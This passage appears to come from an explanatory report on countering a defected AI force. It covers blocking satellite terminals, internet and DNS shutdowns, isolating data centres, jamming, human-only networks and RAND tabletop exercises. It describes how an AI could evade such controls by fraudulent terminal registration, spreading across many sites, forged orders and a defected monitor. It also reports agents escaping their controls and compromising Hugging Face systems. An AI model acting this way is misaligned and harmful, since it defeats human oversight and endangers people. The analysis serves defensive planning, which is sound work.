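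Russia tried to get back on the list by deception. Its agents posed as Ukrainian soldiers who had bought a terminal but couldn't register it, and offered to pay civilians to register it for them. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, detained several people for registering terminals for Russia and had those terminals blocked. An AI could hold thousands of such conversations at once. If a list held 50,000 terminals and one in 1,000 was registered by fraud, the AI side would have 50 working terminals, enough to reconnect a data centre with groups of machines in many places.

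Even so, 50 terminals are far fewer than thousands, and people could eventually find each one. Officials could make fraud harder by checking every terminal in person and keeping the list on paper, away from software the AI might control. They would need to do this before a defection, since Ukraine's list took several days and a defected force might do the most damage in the first few hours.

They would also need the cooperation of whoever owns the network. The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, cut off Ukrainian forces during an operation around Crimea in 2022, saying he feared nuclear escalation. In 2026, SpaceX gave Ukraine a one-sided advantage. A government would want an agreement with the company in advance, and some assurance that people rather than AI operated its controls.

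### Shutting down the whole internet

An internet shutdown would be much less selective. Vermeer examined three parts of the internet to assess whether the United States could shut it down worldwide, alone and at short notice, to stop a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating its copies.

| Part | What it does | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Finds paths for data between roughly 200,000 separate networks | No central body controls it, and most of the largest operators are probably outside the United States |
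| Naming | Turns names that people can remember into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run the top level through nearly 2,000 servers, and stored records would keep most names working for about a day |
| Physical connections | Carry the data | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines |

To stop routing, a government would need to control most of the major operators at once, and automatic monitoring might begin to reverse the change. Vermeer considers the naming system a more practical target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. Disconnecting every physical link quickly enough to matter would be impossible, and even a very successful attempt would probably only slow the world's traffic.

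A successful internet shutdown might hurt humans more than defected AI systems. Engineers designed much of the internet's machinery for human convenience, and Vermeer describes the naming system as a solution to a human problem. Without it, a nurse who types the name of a hospital's records system gets an error message and can't continue. A capable AI might need the service much less. If humans kept 60 per cent of their fighting power and the AI side kept 90, the ratio of human to AI power would fall by a third. Less capable defected systems, such as logistics software written to use ordinary internet services, might lose as much as people do or more.

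Removing the AI without the internet would also be slow. Suppose a team in one city discovers how to recognise a hidden copy. Teams elsewhere and the manufacturers of the affected equipment, some of them abroad, would need that information. If it has to travel by courier or voice radio, other teams may spend days searching the wrong machines. Vermeer also discusses a speculative narrow AI tool that would spread between computers and delete the rogue AI. An internet shutdown would hinder that tool too, so a government might have to choose between the shutdown and the tool.

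### Narrower cuts

People could instead isolate a data centre that runs the AI side's remote models. This would disconnect every weapon that depended on those models, and the humans affected would mainly be the data centre's other customers. If people cut only the outside lines, the models would keep running and engineers could study them, but the models would regain outside access if anyone reconnected the building. Cutting the power would stop the models once the backup generators ran out of fuel.

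Finding every site is the hard part. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off in one place. If a model runs at ten sites and people have a 95 per cent chance of isolating each one, they isolate all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Isolating nine sites may still help, because it leaves the AI with much less computing power, but the tenth could go on directing weapons.

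Speed also matters, and Somani and colleagues urge AI developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. OpenAI overhauled its response system after some AI agents escaped their controls and together compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company now wants fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases, with an AI monitor watching other AIs. Such a system could act before a person had read the first alert, but it would help little if the monitor had also defected.

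Jamming works at the other end of the link, near the weapons. It affects nearby radios most, because in open country a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A jammer that overwhelms drones one kilometre away reaches a command post ten kilometres away at a hundredth of the strength. Soldiers beside the jammer would lose their own radios on the same frequencies, though they could use wire. But the Institute for the Study of War's account of the Russian drone campaign describes drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and others that relay signals from one to the next, so jamming one drone's own link to its pilot may not be enough. A jammer also gives away its position whenever it transmits.

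People could also make a blackout selective by building separate networks that no AI system can use, then cutting everything else. Suppose a general blackout leaves humans with 40 per cent of their power and the AI side with 50. If a simple human-only network of wires and voice radios raised the human figure to 60, the blackout would hurt the AI side more. The network would only need to carry the most important messages, such as orders, warnings and requests for fire.

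The backup communications that armies already plan for could provide part of a human-only network, but many of them contain computers, and AI may have written or updated their software. A human-only network could also be linked to the one AI uses by a careless connection, such as an officer plugging a laptop into both. The safest human-only networks are therefore the simplest, which carry the least information.

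### When the enemy can read the messages

If the AI side can read the human network, humans may gain by cutting it even if they lose much of their strength. Suppose humans have 100 units of strength and the AI side has 80 to defend four data centres. If the AI side can read human plans, it puts all 80 units at the centre humans intend to attack, which leaves them an advantage of only five to four. Cutting the network reduces human strength to 60 units, but the AI side no longer knows the target and leaves 20 units at each centre. Humans then have a three-to-one advantage where they attack.

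If fighting power is measured only in units, this blackout fails the relative-loss test badly, because the humans have lost 40 per cent of theirs and the AI side has lost none. The test gives the right answer only if fighting power includes knowing where to use a force. The humans' advantage would also disappear if the AI side spotted the attackers on the road and could still call in its other units.

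False orders can do more harm than silence. A battalion that would keep guarding its bridge if it heard nothing may leave if it receives a convincing order to go. Russian intelligence officers already often deceive people in Ukraine by phone or online, pretending to work for Ukrainian intelligence or the police and persuading them to break the law. OSW describes this as part of a wider effort to recruit Ukrainians for arson and sabotage. An AI that had read an army's messages for months could imitate a particular general writing to a particular colonel.

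A post on an online forum uses a lopsided game of chess to argue for secure channels. Black sees the whole board, while White sees only White's own pieces and the black pawns. Black's other pieces move in secret unless they capture something or give check. People would be in White's position if an AI of roughly human ability had hacked phones and cameras everywhere. The post recommends that leaders confer through secure channels, such as in rooms built to keep out eavesdroppers, so that the AI would have to prepare for several possible human plans instead of one.

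The argument is sound for planning, but a secure room hides only the conversation. Leaders still have to get their orders to the troops, and a drone or a traffic camera may record 60 trucks leaving a barracks. Secrecy can hide some of the human forces, but it doesn't help people find the AI's. A much cleverer AI might also guess the plan from very little evidence.

People could also communicate securely without a blackout. They could make their real plans face to face, leave the compromised network running, and fill it with false plans. This would keep hospitals and supply depots connected and could draw the AI side's forces to the wrong place. But loyal units might believe the false plans too, unless a courier had reached them first.

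### What officials asked for

Players in RAND's four exercises on the Robot Insurgency scenario wanted both secure communications and a targeted shutdown. Smith and colleagues ran the exercises over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players in each. All 11 players in the fourth exercise were current or former government officials, three of them senior, while the third had one such official and 11 analysts. The groups' agreement on the main needs is more persuasive because their members had different backgrounds, though a tabletop discussion can't show how a proposal would work in combat.

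In the first turn, players knew about the deadly cyberattack but not who was behind it, and the responses they preferred for the two possible culprits were incompatible. If China was responsible, they thought the United States should mobilise to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. A government that cut its international links while still unsure might lose its means of identifying the attacker or asking for help.

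Once players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, every group proposed responses that needed large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group raised the problem of compromised telecommunications. The others may have assumed that the phones would still work, which is an easy mistake to make when players can talk to each other in person.

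Players had doubts about a targeted shutdown partly because they lacked information. Officials would first need to know which machines were in use and which were vulnerable. Players had so little information about critical infrastructure that they fell back on the government's standard list of sectors. Private companies build and run most of the machines, some of them overseas, so those companies would have to help on short notice. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case the AI had taken over the software. In two exercises, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

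Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Either way, the government would need a way to tell people which machines to leave alone. Every group also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that both governments would know how to use it in the crisis.
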